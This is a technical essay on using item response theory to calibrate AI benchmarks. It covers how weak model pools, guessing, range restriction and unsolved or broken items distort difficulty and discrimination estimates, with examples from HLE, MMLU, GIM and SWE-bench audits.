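The formulas assume that the analyst knows each respondent's ability exactly. Thissen and Wainer justify this by noting that a tester can always measure ability more precisely by giving more established items, but they still call their results lower limits. The assumption suits AI models better than people in that a model can answer thousands of items without tiring, but worse in that the parameters of those items usually come from the same small pool. Bjermo and colleagues allow for uncertain abilities by replacing P with its average over the abilities that a respondent might have. This flattens the curve, so each answer carries less information about the item. *Sampling Variances and Covariances of Parameter Estimates in Item Response Theory* (1982) develops standard errors for when both abilities and item parameters are unknown.

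Rare successes are a more serious problem for the example item. A standard error from Fisher information describes the spread of estimates in large samples, where they follow a bell-shaped curve around the true value. Thissen and Wainer consider their figures reasonable for 100 respondents or more, but even a large pool can contain very few successes on a hard item. With 0.61 expected successes, the distribution of estimates is far from bell-shaped.

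There is a 27% chance that exactly one of the 40 models solves the item and that it is one of the ten at θ = 1. In that case, the likelihood keeps rising as the curve gets steeper, because a nearly vertical curve can match the one-in-ten success rate at θ = 1 while predicting no successes at lower abilities. The estimate of a goes to infinity, and the estimate of b falls to 1, the ability of the best models in the pool. There is a 6% chance that the only success comes from a model at θ = 0 instead, and the best-fitting values are then a = 0.43 and b = 8.3. A change in which model solves the item can therefore move the estimated difficulty from 1 to 8.3, when the true value is 3.

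If no model solves the item, the estimated difficulty itself goes to infinity. In roughly seven in eight calibrations, no model below θ = 1 succeeds. Maximum likelihood has no finite solution for the item in any of these, so the standard error of 3.5 describes an estimate that usually doesn't exist.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe both kinds of runaway estimate and note that small pools make them more likely. Their priors keep the estimates finite. In the split-half check on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the selected items kept 76% of their discrimination with priors and 38% without. Priors helped similarly on AdvBench.

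Repeated attempts can produce more successes without more models. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) runs each model several times on each item and fits the number of correct answers. By the formula, five attempts per model would cut the standard error of b in the example from 3.5 to 1.6. The real improvement would be smaller because the formula assumes independent attempts, whereas a model that lacks a fact or a method will tend to fail every time, and one that happens to know the trick may always succeed.

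### Lucky answers on multiple-choice items

On a hard multiple-choice item, most of a weak model's successes are lucky guesses, so they are less informative than the rare successes discussed so far. If the example item had four options and a guessing floor of 25%, the pool would be expected to give 10.5 correct answers. If the item were so hard that every model had to guess, the expected number would be 10.0. Chance alone gives that total a standard deviation of about 2.7, so a difference of half an answer is too small to distinguish the two items reliably.

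Guessing removes the most information from the weakest respondents. Even if the analyst knows the guessing floor exactly, an answer's information about b falls by 40% for a model at θ = 3, by 88% at θ = 1, and by 99.8% at θ = −2. The pool as a whole keeps about a tenth of its information. If the analyst also knows a, the standard error of b rises from 0.87 to 2.7. If the analyst has to estimate a, the standard error rises from 3.5 to about 22, so in practice the pool cannot locate the item. Using ten answer options instead of four would help somewhat, since a model at θ = 1 would then keep 30% of its information instead of 12%.

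Leaving the floor out of the formula makes the problem worse. A two-parameter curve must fall towards zero for weak models, but these models succeed about a quarter of the time whatever their ability. If their success rates matched the expected rates exactly, the best-fitting two-parameter curve would have a discrimination of about 0.06 and a difficulty of about 17. The item would look useless at any ability, although it separates models near θ = 3 very well.

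The alternative is to estimate the floor from the data, as the three-parameter model does. Wainer (1981), in *Some Standard Errors in Item Response Theory IRT*, warned that this can "wreak havoc" with the accuracy of an item's location. In the tables of Thissen and Wainer, the loss of accuracy relative to the two-parameter model is greatest for easy items, because too few respondents are weak enough to estimate the floor. The floor is easy to estimate for hard items, where weak respondents are plentiful. For an item with a = 1.5, b = 3 and a floor of 20%, the standard error of the floor would be only 0.07 with a normal pool of 100. The standard errors of b and a would still be 1.8 and 2.4, compared with 1.0 and 0.7 for an item without guessing.

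Weak models can be used to estimate a hard multiple-choice item's floor, the probability that a model with very low ability answers it correctly. *Sequential Estimation in Item Calibration with A Two-Stage Design* (2012) shows that information about the floor keeps growing as ability falls, while joint information about discrimination (a) and difficulty (b) peaks at abilities near the item's difficulty. The paper therefore treats the floor separately when choosing examinees for calibration.

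Many analysts set the floor to the chance level instead of estimating it. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* does this separately for each item. This removes an unknown, but weak models still get some answers right by luck. The standard errors of 2.7 and 22 above already assume a known floor, so fixing it does not reduce them. The chance level can also be wrong for a particular item. A weak model that tends to pick a plausible wrong option will do worse than chance, and its failures will then make the item look very difficult.

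### What simulations and software show

Formulas can cover an isolated item with known abilities, but an actual calibration estimates thousands of items and every respondent's ability at once. Simulation is the usual way to study that case, because the researcher chooses the true values and can compare the estimates with them. In their 18,000 simulated conditions, Jiang and colleagues used three common IRT models and compared four estimation tools from recent benchmark studies:

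- marginal maximum likelihood
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of parameter values
- variational inference, which replaces those draws with a simpler approximate distribution and so runs faster
- a pseudo-Siamese neural network, which uses one branch to estimate the models' abilities and another to estimate the item parameters

They judged each tool on model rankings, predicted performance and item characteristics, as well as on whether it could finish the calculation.

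Given these results, evaluators of large benchmarks have to choose between classical estimators that may not finish running and faster ones that can be unreliable when the pool is small or its abilities are not normally distributed. Skewed, clustered and many-peaked distributions are common in AI benchmark data. They occur when a pool consists of small open-weight models and a few stronger ones, or when it is cut off at the strongest model the budget allowed. The study does not isolate the effect of missing frontier models. Its simulated ability distributions are based on existing benchmark results, so any gap at the top of those results probably carries over into the simulations.

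Extreme items can also cause problems for calibration software. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* applied mirt, a standard package for marginal maximum likelihood, to six real benchmarks with 2,211 models each. Even with that many models, mirt failed to converge on the four largest benchmarks, which had between 1,192 and 12,032 items. The paper attributes this to badly conditioned data, such as items that nearly all models answer alike. The package py-irt, which uses variational inference, was substantially less accurate than the other methods in the paper's simulations, and the researchers did not use it on the real benchmarks.

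The researchers' own method converged on all six benchmarks and ran at least 41 times faster than the alternatives. It estimates a discrimination and an easiness for every item, but they leave error bounds for these estimates to future work. The estimates for an item that two out of 2,211 models solved therefore look as reliable as those for an item that half of them solved.

Screening the data before fitting catches only some of these items. Spagliardi and colleagues discard items whose answers have a variance of 0.01 or less across models. In a pool of 82, a single differing answer gives a variance of 0.012, so the rule removes only items on which all the models agree. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* scores each item by 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers, and requires an average of at least 0.3 over the benchmark. The example item without guessing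 would typically score about 0.06. A benchmark of only such items would fail, but one with enough items of medium difficulty would pass and keep its hard items, with whatever parameters the fit assigned them.

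## How a narrow range of ability distorts discrimination

A hard item often looks less discriminating in a weak pool than it would in a wider one. There are three possible causes, and each needs a different fix: the item's correlation with the total score may have fallen, the software may be measuring its slope in a different unit, or the estimate may be mostly noise.

### Item-total correlations

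The simplest measure of discrimination needs no IRT. It is the item-total correlation, which compares respondents' results on one item with their total scores. An item-rest correlation leaves the item itself out of the total. Both fall when the respondents' abilities vary less, and psychometricians have a standard formula for the loss:

r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation in the full population, r' is the correlation in the narrower pool, and u is the pool's standard deviation of ability divided by the population's. To derive the formula, suppose the item score has a variance of 1 in the full population. Ability explains r² of that variance and leaves 1 − r² unexplained. Narrowing the pool multiplies the explained part by u² and does not change the unexplained part. With r = 0.60 and u = 0.5, the explained part drops from 0.36 to 0.09 while the unexplained part stays at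 0.64, so the correlation falls to √(0.09/0.73), or 0.35.

The formula assumes that selection depends only on ability, that the item score rises linearly with ability, and that the unexplained variance is the same at every ability. It also treats the total score as a perfect measure of ability. But a right-or-wrong item has an S-shaped curve, and its unexplained variance, P(1 − P), is close to zero where success is rare. The table shows how much this matters for the example item (a = 1.5, b = 3). It starts from the earlier population of 60 models, with abilities from −2 to 3, and removes either the 20 weakest or the 20 strongest.

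| Pool | Standard deviation of ability | Correlation by the formula | Correlation from the item's true curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 models | 1.71 | – | 0.46 |
| Without the 20 strongest | 1.12 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Without the 20 weakest | 1.12 | 0.32 | 0.46 |

Removing the weakest models does not lower the correlation, because they almost never solve the item, while removing the strongest eliminates most of it. The formula predicts the same loss for both cuts because they narrow the pool equally. An analyst who ran it backwards from 0.14 to correct for the narrow pool would get 0.20, less than half the true value.

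These are expected correlations, but in a real pool of 40 models, usually none or only one would solve the item. The correlation is undefined if no model solves it, and cannot exceed 0.21 if only one does, even if that model is among the ten best. A filter that required a correlation of at least 0.3 would therefore reject this item in nearly every calibration.

### The unit of the slope

The slope in the two-parameter model does not depend on the pool's spread in this way, but the spread does affect the slope's unit when a program sets the pool's standard deviation to 1. If the pool has a standard deviation of σ on some reference scale, the program reports a slope of a·σ instead of a. An item with a slope of 1.5 in one pool gets a slope of 0.75 in a pool half as spread out, because one unit of ability covers half the distance.

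For the example item, calibration on all 60 models would give a = 2.56 and b = 1.46 on the standardised scale, compared with a = 1.68 and b = 3.13 for the weaker 40. Both results are free of error, since they predict the same chances of success.

The change of unit shrinks every slope in the calibration by the same proportion, here 35%, so it can't change which items look most discriminating. If only the hard items have lost discrimination relative to the others, something else is the cause. The unit matters when someone compares slopes between papers or applies a fixed cutoff. A rule that kept items with slopes above 2 would keep this item after the wide calibration and drop it after the narrow one. A prior centred on a fixed slope has the same problem, because it favours a different true steepness in each pool.

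### Linking through shared items

Linking repairs the unit. If two calibrations contain some of the same items, the analyst can use these shared items, or anchors, to convert one scale into the other. Let X be the narrow pool's scale and Y the wide pool's, with θ_Y = A·θ_X + B. A common method matches the mean and standard deviation of the anchors' difficulties:

A = SD(b_Y) / SD(b_X)

B = mean(b_Y) − A·mean(b_X)

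The difficulty of any other item then becomes A·b_X + B, and its slope becomes a_X / A. Suppose three anchor items have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on the original scale. The narrow calibration places them at −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and the wide one at −0.88, −0.29 and 0.29. This gives A = 0.655 and B = −0.586, which change the hard item's slope from 1.68 to 2.56 and its difficulty from 3.13 to 1.46.

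Errors in the conversion grow with distance from the anchors. If A were 10% too large, the middle anchor would not move, but the hard item would move by 0.18. Using hard items as anchors would be worse, because one extreme difficulty estimate can dominate the standard deviation. The best anchors are items of moderate difficulty that both pools measure well.

*Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) also matches means and standard deviations, in a simulation check. The researchers generated new data from their fitted model, refitted the model to those data, and aligned the two sets of parameters before measuring the errors. Another option is to keep one set of item parameters fixed. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) scores language models' answers using item parameters from human data and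 applies the human standardisation, which puts both groups' abilities on one scale.

Shared respondents can also link the scales. Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU results from the Open LLM Leaderboard and HELM, which had 22 models in common, and gave each of these models a single ability per subject. But the leaderboard data gave the probability that a model assigned to the correct option, while HELM recorded whether its answer was right. The HELM data tended to produce higher ability estimates for the same models. This kind of link mixes differences between test procedures with differences between scales.

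A sound conversion should also be the same whichever respondents are used to estimate it. This requirement is called population invariance, and *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement* discusses it for equating, the strict form of linking that makes scores interchangeable. An analyst who links two scales through Llama models assumes that closed models would have given the same A and B. That assumption is risky because open model families differ greatly from one another on individual MMLU items.

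### Noise and priors

Linking does not improve a poor estimate. In the invented pool, the hard item's slope has a standard error of 2.2, compared with 0.46 for the equally steep item at b = 0.

A prior replaces this scatter with a bias towards the prior's mean. Suppose both items have a true slope of 1.5, and an analyst uses a normal prior for slopes with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. Weighting the prior and the data by their precision gives an average estimated slope of about 1.27 for the item at b = 0 and about 1.02 for the hard item. The item at b = 0 ranks higher only because the pool's responses provide more information about its slope.

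A model's answer probabilities can reduce the noise because they carry more detail than right-or-wrong scores. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, adding 50 models with probability data to 100 models with right-or-wrong data gave slightly smaller standard errors for the items than adding 100 more models with right-or-wrong data. However, they drew abilities from a standard normal distribution and difficulties from between −2 and 2, so some respondents could answer even the hardest items correctly. These probabilities are unavailable for many closed models, and a reasoning model that works through a problem first has no direct probability for its final answer.

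### What parameter invariance promises

In item response theory, an item's parameters are not supposed to depend on which group took the test. Dorans (1990), in *Item Parameter Invariance*, called this property the cornerstone of the theory. The item curve gives the chance of success at each ability, regardless of how many respondents have that ability. If the model holds, removing the strongest respondents leaves the item's discrimination (a) and difficulty (b) unchanged, apart from the choice of scale.

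In principle, weak respondents are then enough to locate a hard item, because the log-odds of success, a(θ − b), are linear in θ and two points determine a line. The example item has log-odds of −4.5 at θ = 0 and −3 at θ = 1, so the slope is 1.5 and the line reaches zero, or even odds, at θ = 3.

But invariance applies to the true parameters, and the analyst has only estimates. The success rates at those two abilities are 1.1% and 4.7%, and small errors in them change the slope of the line. Even with 1,000 models at each ability, the standard error would be 0.34 for the slope and 0.50 for the difficulty.

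Invariance also depends on the measurement model being correct, even at abilities where the pool has no respondents. A guessing floor bends the line at low abilities. A second skill that weak models lack, or a method that only the newest models use, could bend it higher up, and a weak pool's answers would not show this. Rupp, in *Investigations of parameter invariance in IRT models*, observes that researchers often treat invariance as a guaranteed feature of a measurement model and argues that studying it properly requires a precise mathematical definition.

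Spagliardi and colleagues warn that their item parameters depend on the population of models they tested and are not intrinsic to the items, whereas Zhou and colleagues describe their own estimates as intrinsic. Zhou and colleagues retrained their network on random subsets of the items and compared the results with those from the full data. The correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.95 for difficulty and from 0.74 to 0.82 for discrimination. However, the same twelve models answered the items each time, so the experiment did not test whether the estimates would hold for different models, as invariance requires.

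The comparison of early and recent models on MMLU is a better test. Rescaling does not affect a correlation, so a change of unit can't explain the disagreement between the two sets of item difficulties.

### Hard items in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, filtered to remove those that models of the time could reliably answer. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, calibrated HLE's text-only multiple-choice questions on 29 models, ranging from Mistral-7B to Claude Opus 4.7. They excluded the 85 questions that every model failed. The models' average success rate on the remaining 428 was 17%.

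The hardest items tended to have lower discrimination, and the subjects with the lowest and highest median discrimination fit this pattern. Engineering had the lowest median discrimination, 0.77, and the highest median difficulty, 1.65. Computer science and AI had the highest median discrimination, 2.63, and a median difficulty of about 0.10. The median discrimination over all items was 1.49.

A shortage of strong models could explain this. The middle 80% of the models had abilities between −1.14 and −0.26, a range of less than one unit, and only two or three models were above zero. Guessing is also a plausible cause, because the questions had between 2 and 21 answer options and the researchers used the two-parameter formula, which has no guessing floor. Lucky answers by weak models would therefore flatten the curves of hard items. Some of the items may also be poor questions that would not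 separate stronger models either. A change of unit cannot be the cause, because all the items share one scale.

The slopes were also unstable at the high end. Depending on the random starting point of the fit, 14% to 26% of items had estimated slopes above 5, which the researchers capped at 5. The estimated difficulties also changed with the starting point, although the order of the fields at the extremes was stable.

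Sharma and colleagues simulated answers to test whether 29 models were enough to detect separate abilities for different fields. These simulations reused the estimated slopes and difficulties, so they cannot show whether the link between difficulty and discrimination is real. A simulation could test this by giving hard and easy items the same slopes, adding guessing, and refitting the two-parameter model. If the hard items still came out with low slopes, the pattern in HLE would need no further explanation.

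The simulations do provide evidence about invariance, which requires a single ability. Items from the same field clustered no more than a single ability would predict. But models that were strong in one field were less reliably strong in another than the fitted model implies. The median rank correlation between models' scores in different fields was 0.43, whereas the simulations with one ability averaged 0.68.

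Zhou and colleagues found no such link between difficulty and discrimination. They ranked eleven benchmarks on both properties, and the correlation between the two rankings is exactly zero. TheoremQA, a set of university-level science problems, ranked first for difficulty and tenth for discrimination, while MATH, a set of competition problems, ranked fourth for difficulty and first for discrimination. This is compatible with a range effect in HLE. Zhou's pool included eight strong models that could handle most of the items, so even hard items had models both above and below their difficulty. TheoremQA and the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, which ranked last for discrimination, also had the lowest estimated ceilings on success. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to unclear or underspecified questions, which adding stronger models would not fix.

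### Items with almost no slope

The MMLU study by Takayama and Shimizu, who fitted each subject separately, has a far larger pool of 6,544 model entries, but its hard subjects also have the lowest slopes.

| Subject | Mean discrimination | Items with zero slope | Median difficulty of the other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school government and politics | 1.93 | 5 of 193 | −0.94 |
| High school psychology | 1.87 | 62 of 545 | −0.90 |
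| College mathematics | 0.24 | 58 of 100 | 1.19 |
| Abstract algebra | 0.17 | 46 of 100 | 2.11 |
| High school mathematics | 0.16 | 121 of 270 | 2.33 |

Eleven of the 57 subjects had a median difficulty above zero, and in all eleven the mean discrimination was about 0.5 or lower.

With thousands of respondents, sampling noise is unlikely to explain such a regular pattern. The scaling may explain part of it, since each subject has its own scale with a standard deviation of 1. If the models differed less in mathematics than in politics, this would shrink the mathematics slopes. Guessing probably matters more, because a model that can't solve a four-option question will still assign the right option a sizeable probability.

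The test procedure also limited how well models could perform. The leaderboard compared the likelihoods of the answer options, and HELM allowed only one token of output, so no model could write out a calculation. Reasoning models write out calculations before they answer, so the slopes in the table are a poor guide to how well the mathematics items would separate them.

A single ability also explains the models' answers poorly in these subjects. The strongest shared pattern in the answers accounts for 12.7 times as much variation as the second strongest in high school psychology, but only 1.7 times as much in abstract algebra. Takayama and Shimizu treat this analysis as exploratory, but it suggests that invariance is least likely to hold in some of the subjects with the hardest items.

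Very low slopes make difficulty estimates meaningless as well. Software often fits the log-odds as a slope times ability plus an intercept, and calculates the difficulty afterwards:

b = −intercept / slope

An item with an intercept of −3.5 has a difficulty of 35 if its slope is 0.10 and 70 if its slope is 0.05. Yet the two curves are almost identical within the pool's ability range, with success rates of 3.2% and 3.1% at θ = 1. Difficulty is undefined when the slope is zero, as it was for 3,697 of the 14,042 MMLU items (26%). The fit did not allow negative slopes, so an item would get a slope of zero if weaker models did at least as well on it as stronger ones.

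Takayama and Shimizu report the median error in the difficulty estimates because a few items with slopes just above zero dominated the average. For such items, the predicted success rate at a stated ability would be a more stable number to publish.

An item with zero slope carries no Fisher information at any ability, so an adaptive test that selects by information will never choose it. If the estimated slope is zero only because the models in the pool were too weak or could not write out their reasoning, the test will never collect the responses from stronger models that could correct the estimate.

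### Choosing items by discrimination

Test builders who select for high discrimination can lose good hard items even when their estimates of it are accurate. For three items with known parameters, the table compares the total information each item gives about the abilities of the 40 models in the invented pool with the information it gives about one stronger model.

| Item | Information summed over the pool | Information about a model at θ = 3 |
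|---|---|---|
| a = 1.5, b = 0 | 13.4 | 0.02 |
| a = 0.75, b = 0 | 4.7 | 0.05 |
| a = 1.5, b = 3 | 1.3 | 0.56 |

Ranking items by their total information for the pool would put the hard item last, behind a shallow item with half its slope. For the stronger model, the hard item provides more information than ten of the shallow ones. Selecting by slope alone would rank the two steep items equally only if the slope estimates were accurate. With the prior described above, the middle item would rank first.

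In HLE, for example, keeping only items with slopes above the overall median of 1.49 would remove more than half of the engineering questions, whose median slope is 0.77. Yet 69% of the information in the engineering items lies above θ = 0, where the strongest models are, compared with 42% for mathematics.

To test selection by discrimination, Zhou and colleagues picked the 1,000 most discriminating items and compared the resulting model ranking with a human-preference ranking from two public leaderboards. They had added four weak models to their pool because strong models alone would solve most items and hide the differences in discrimination. With the weak models included, the variance of model scores on the selected items was 0.181, over four times the variance on the full set. Without them, it was zero to four decimal places. The selected items separated strong models from weak ones but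 not the strong models from each other.

For the strong models, agreement with the human ranking rose from a Kendall's τ of 0.24 with all the items to 0.90 with 1,000 items selected by Fisher information. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

Mandujano Reyes got a less favourable result with the same data. Here the target was the ranking from the full set of items, because some of the old models no longer had usable scores on the public leaderboards. Selecting 1,000 items by Fisher information gave a τ of 0.66, while random selections averaged above 0.99. The studies are compatible, since the full set agreed poorly with human preferences about the strong models. Mandujano Reyes also points out that random selections can easily match a target that comes from the same fitted model.

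The selection did poorly partly because it treated each estimated difficulty as exact. Averaging the information over a range of plausible difficulties raised τ to 0.91 and reduced the share of items with practically no information at the top of the ability range from 88% to 6.5%. Averaging adds no data about hard items, but it stops a builder from discarding an item because of a single uncertain estimate.

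A simpler safeguard is to reserve places for hard items. Spagliardi and colleagues set quotas by dividing items into four equal groups by difficulty and selecting from each group in turn. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, the ranking from 68 items chosen this way had a correlation of 0.84 with the full ranking, compared with 0.68 without quotas. On AIR-Bench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, quotas slightly lowered the correlation for six items, from 0.88 to 0.84. The ten models used for each check came from the same collection as the calibration models, so the checks did not measure how much the reserved hard items would help with a stronger model.

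## Items that no calibrating model solves

A quota for hard items works only if each item has a difficulty estimate to sort it by. A zero-solve item, which no model in the calibration pool answers correctly, has no difficulty estimate unless the analyst adds an assumption. With the invented pool, the example item is more likely than not to be a zero-solve item.

### Why the estimate is infinite

When every model fails an item, the likelihood is the product of the models' chances of failing. Raising the difficulty, b, raises each of these chances, so a higher b always fits better. The table shows this for the invented pool with the discrimination a fixed at 1.

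| Assumed difficulty | Chance that all 40 models fail |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 13% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 7 | 96% |
| 10 | 99.8% |

As the difficulty b grows, the log-likelihood rises at a rate equal to the discrimination a times the expected number of correct answers. That number shrinks but never reaches zero, so the maximum-likelihood difficulty is infinite. A program that prints a finite value stopped when the gains became too small, and the value depends on its stopping rule. Estimating a as well doesn't help, because a nearly vertical response curve just above the best models (θ = 1) also predicts 40 failures.

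The failures set a rough lower limit on the item's difficulty but no upper limit. With a = 1, 40 failures would be very unlikely at a difficulty of 2, so the item is almost certainly harder than that.

### Dropping, capping and priors

The simplest response is to drop the item. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed unanswered items and those on which every model got the same result, reducing their safety collection from 5,255 items to 5,067. Like the filter that Wang and colleagues used, this may discard items needed to measure a stronger model.

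Another option is to cap the estimate. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to look for wrong answer keys in seven benchmarks. They kept all difficulties between −2 and 2, on a scale where the models' abilities have a standard deviation of 1. The cap helped them find wrong keys, because removing the upper limit lowered precision among the 200 items they suspected most by about five percentage points. But a capped difficulty of 2 only means "2 or more", so it doesn't show how hard the item is beyond that point.

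A prior gives a finite answer without a hard limit. Suppose the analyst fixes a at 1 and assumes that difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The failures push b upwards at a rate equal to the expected number of correct answers, and the prior pulls it back at a rate of b/s². The most probable difficulty is where the two balance:

expected number of correct answers = b / s²

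| Standard deviation of the prior | Most probable difficulty | 95% range | Most probable difficulty if the pool had 400 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1.7 to 3.9 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 2.7 to 8.5 | 6.4 |

The same 40 failures give a difficulty of 2.6 under the narrower prior and 4.4 under the wider one. If the difficulty were 2.6, we would expect two to three correct answers from the pool, and the chance of seeing none would be only about 6%. The 2.6 estimate still appears to be the better measurement, because the stronger assumption behind it also gives it a narrower range.

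The last column shows the estimated difficulty if ten times as many models, at the same four abilities, tried the item and all of them failed. The estimate rises by about two units even though no stronger model has tried the item. Two laboratories with equally weak pools of different sizes would therefore report different difficulties for the same unsolved item.

Within one calibration, all items that no model solved get the same difficulty estimate if the same models attempted them, because the data for each item are the same column of zeros. The responses therefore can't be used to tell which of these items are harder. If some models skipped some items, the estimates will differ, but the differences reflect only which models attempted each item.

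### How many items go unsolved

*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) fitted a Rasch model to the answers of 32 models to get a continuous measure of difficulty for a study of models' internal states. The models ranged from the small open-weight Zephyr-7B to Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, and each normally had five runs on each problem. All 32 models failed every run on 43 of the 500 competitive programming problems (8.6%) and 30 of the 500 mathematics problems (6%). At least one model solved each of the 500 logic puzzles.

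The answer format probably explains why the logic set had no zero-solve items. Each puzzle has only two possible answers, because the task is to decide whether a set of conditions can hold together. If 32 models each guessed once at random, the chance that all would be wrong is about one in four billion. A weak model has almost no chance of solving a programming problem by luck. The logic set could therefore contain puzzles that no model in the pool can really solve but that some models answered correctly by guessing.

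Gjølbye and colleagues used a convention tied to the prior to assign difficulties to the unsolved items. Their main analyses use only the rank order of the difficulties, so the exact value matters little as long as it is higher than those of the other items. The 43 unsolved programming problems therefore tie for hardest. The order hardly changed when they left out any one of the 32 models, but that check cannot show which of the 43 is hardest.

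Multiple-choice items can also go unsolved. Sharma and colleagues excluded 85 questions as unsolved from Humanity's Last Exam, or 17% of its text-only multiple-choice set. The benchmark's filtering against earlier models helped raise that share.

Extra runs of the same models do not extend the pool's range. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 20 responses per item from each of six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, 62% of items showed no fitted improvement from the weakest model to the strongest. These included items that every model could answer and items that stronger models answered less well, so 62% is not the share of items that no model solved. Hu and colleagues gave all items without fitted improvement a placeholder position and left them out of their summaries of where models begin to succeed.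 This keeps the items in the collection without treating the placeholder as a measurement.

### Partial credit and difficulties far above the frontier

Partial credit can reveal differences between items that no model fully solves. In GIM, the benchmark by Patel and colleagues, 528 of the 820 problems have a rubric, typically with about six criteria, and five language models act as judges. Each answer gets a score p between 0 and 1. The analysis squeezes this score slightly, so that 0 and 1 have finite logits, and converts it:

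p′ = 0.998p + 0.001

y = ln(p′ / (1 − p′))

A score of 0 becomes −6.9 and a perfect score becomes 6.9. The fit then treats y as a straight line in ability, plus a term γ for the judge's leniency and a random error:

y = a(θ − b) + γ + error

The difficulty, b, is the ability at which a judge of average leniency would be expected to give half marks. A full solution may require an ability above b.

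The fitted difficulties range from about −8.8 to 14.9, and 5% of items are above 10.3. The strongest model configuration, GPT-5.4 Pro at its highest reasoning setting, has an ability of about 1.63, and the weakest reported has −1.65. The hardest items are about 13 logits above the strongest model, roughly four times the distance between the strongest and weakest models.

The linear formula shows how such values arise. Averaged over models and judges, it becomes:

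b = average ability − (average y) / a

If every model scores 0 on an item, the average y is −6.9. Since the average ability in the pool is close to 0, the difficulty b is roughly 6.9/a, where a is the slope. A slope of 1 gives a difficulty of 6.9, 0.5 gives 13.8, and about 0.46 gives 14.9. But the scores on such an item contain no information about the slope. A flat line fits them perfectly, which would again make the difficulty infinite. A penalty in the fitting procedure prevents this by pulling every slope towards 1.

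The difficulty of an item that every model fails depends on the strength of this penalty and on the constant 0.001 in the squeeze. If the constant were 0.0001, a score of 0 would become −9.2, and the item's difficulty would rise by a third at the same slope. Patel and colleagues found that varying the constant and the penalty left the item parameters essentially unchanged. That is reassuring for the benchmark as a whole, but when an item's scores are all zero, little besides the constant and the penalty determines its difficulty b.

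An item can also get a high difficulty if models earn steady partial credit on it. The next table gives invented average scores for three items at two abilities, and the straight line through each item's two scores, fitted with no penalty on the slope.

| Score at θ = −1 | Score at θ = 1 | Slope | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 0.67 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 22% | 0.06 | 22 |
| 0% | 0% | 0 | Infinite |

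The extrapolation for the first item is short and follows a visible trend, so it is reasonable to expect a model somewhat above θ = 2 to get half marks. The second item gets a difficulty of 22, although the weaker models do better on it than on the first. Perhaps every model satisfies one easy criterion and none satisfies the rest. The second item's difficulty mainly reflects the lack of improvement from weaker to stronger models in the pool, and a new method could take a model from 22% to full marks in one step.

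A GIM difficulty of 14.9 therefore supports the conclusion that the item is beyond current models. It does not show that a model needs 13 more units of ability to reach half marks, or that the item is harder than one at 10. Patel and colleagues describe the items above 5 as a reserve that every configuration currently fails, and attribute these items' low slopes partly to the limit on the scores. Their leave-one-out test checks the models' abilities, not these difficulties. For such an item, the models' average and best scores would be more informative than b.

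### Telling hard items from broken ones

Some items go unsolved because the answer key is wrong or the test rejects correct solutions. These items appear infinitely hard in a two-parameter item response model.

Stronger pools leave fewer unsolved items, but a larger share of them will be broken. Suppose 30 of a benchmark's 1,000 items are broken and impossible to pass. If a weak pool also fails 100 sound items, 23% of the unsolved items are broken. If a stronger pool fails only 10 sound items, the share is 75%. Benchmark builders create the same effect when they remove items that models can solve. GIM tested draft problems on leading models and revised or discarded the easy ones, although it also put every problem through two rounds of review for correctness.

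Of the 20,986 items Land and Bikel examined, 27 had a reference answer that none of the 108 generative models chose. (The study's other six models were reward models, which score answers instead of writing them.) After inspecting the 27 by hand, they judged 22 to be mislabelled and the other five to have no clear best answer, so none seemed simply hard. In one item, the user asked for a Java program, and the response marked as the better of two was a single sentence with no code.

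Most of these items come from RM-Bench, which asks which of two responses is better, so they are not typical of hard benchmark questions. Random guessing would succeed half the time, so if every model picks the same wrong response, that suggests a shared reason for the choice. A programming problem that every model fails is weaker evidence of a faulty item, because the problem may just be too hard for them.

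Audits of coding benchmarks nevertheless found many faults. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug fixes and feature changes from open-source Python projects. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that the reasoning model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only a particular implementation. One required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. The 138 include problems that o3 solved in some runs, so the fault rate could be different for problems it never solved.

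A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covered all 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, including those that models had solved. Investigator agents under human supervision judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI estimated the share at about 30%. But frontier models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, so models must be able to pass at least about a third of the broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. These faults make an item look too easy, and a search limited to unsolved items would miss them.

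An item can also go unsolved because of how answers are scored. In the mathematics results of Gjølbye and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a lower estimated ability than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (1.02 versus 1.59), although it ranks first on code and logic. The automatic marking looks for a final answer in a particular format, so missed or cut-off answers are a more likely reason for the low estimate than poor mathematics. They may also account for some of the 30 unsolved problems.

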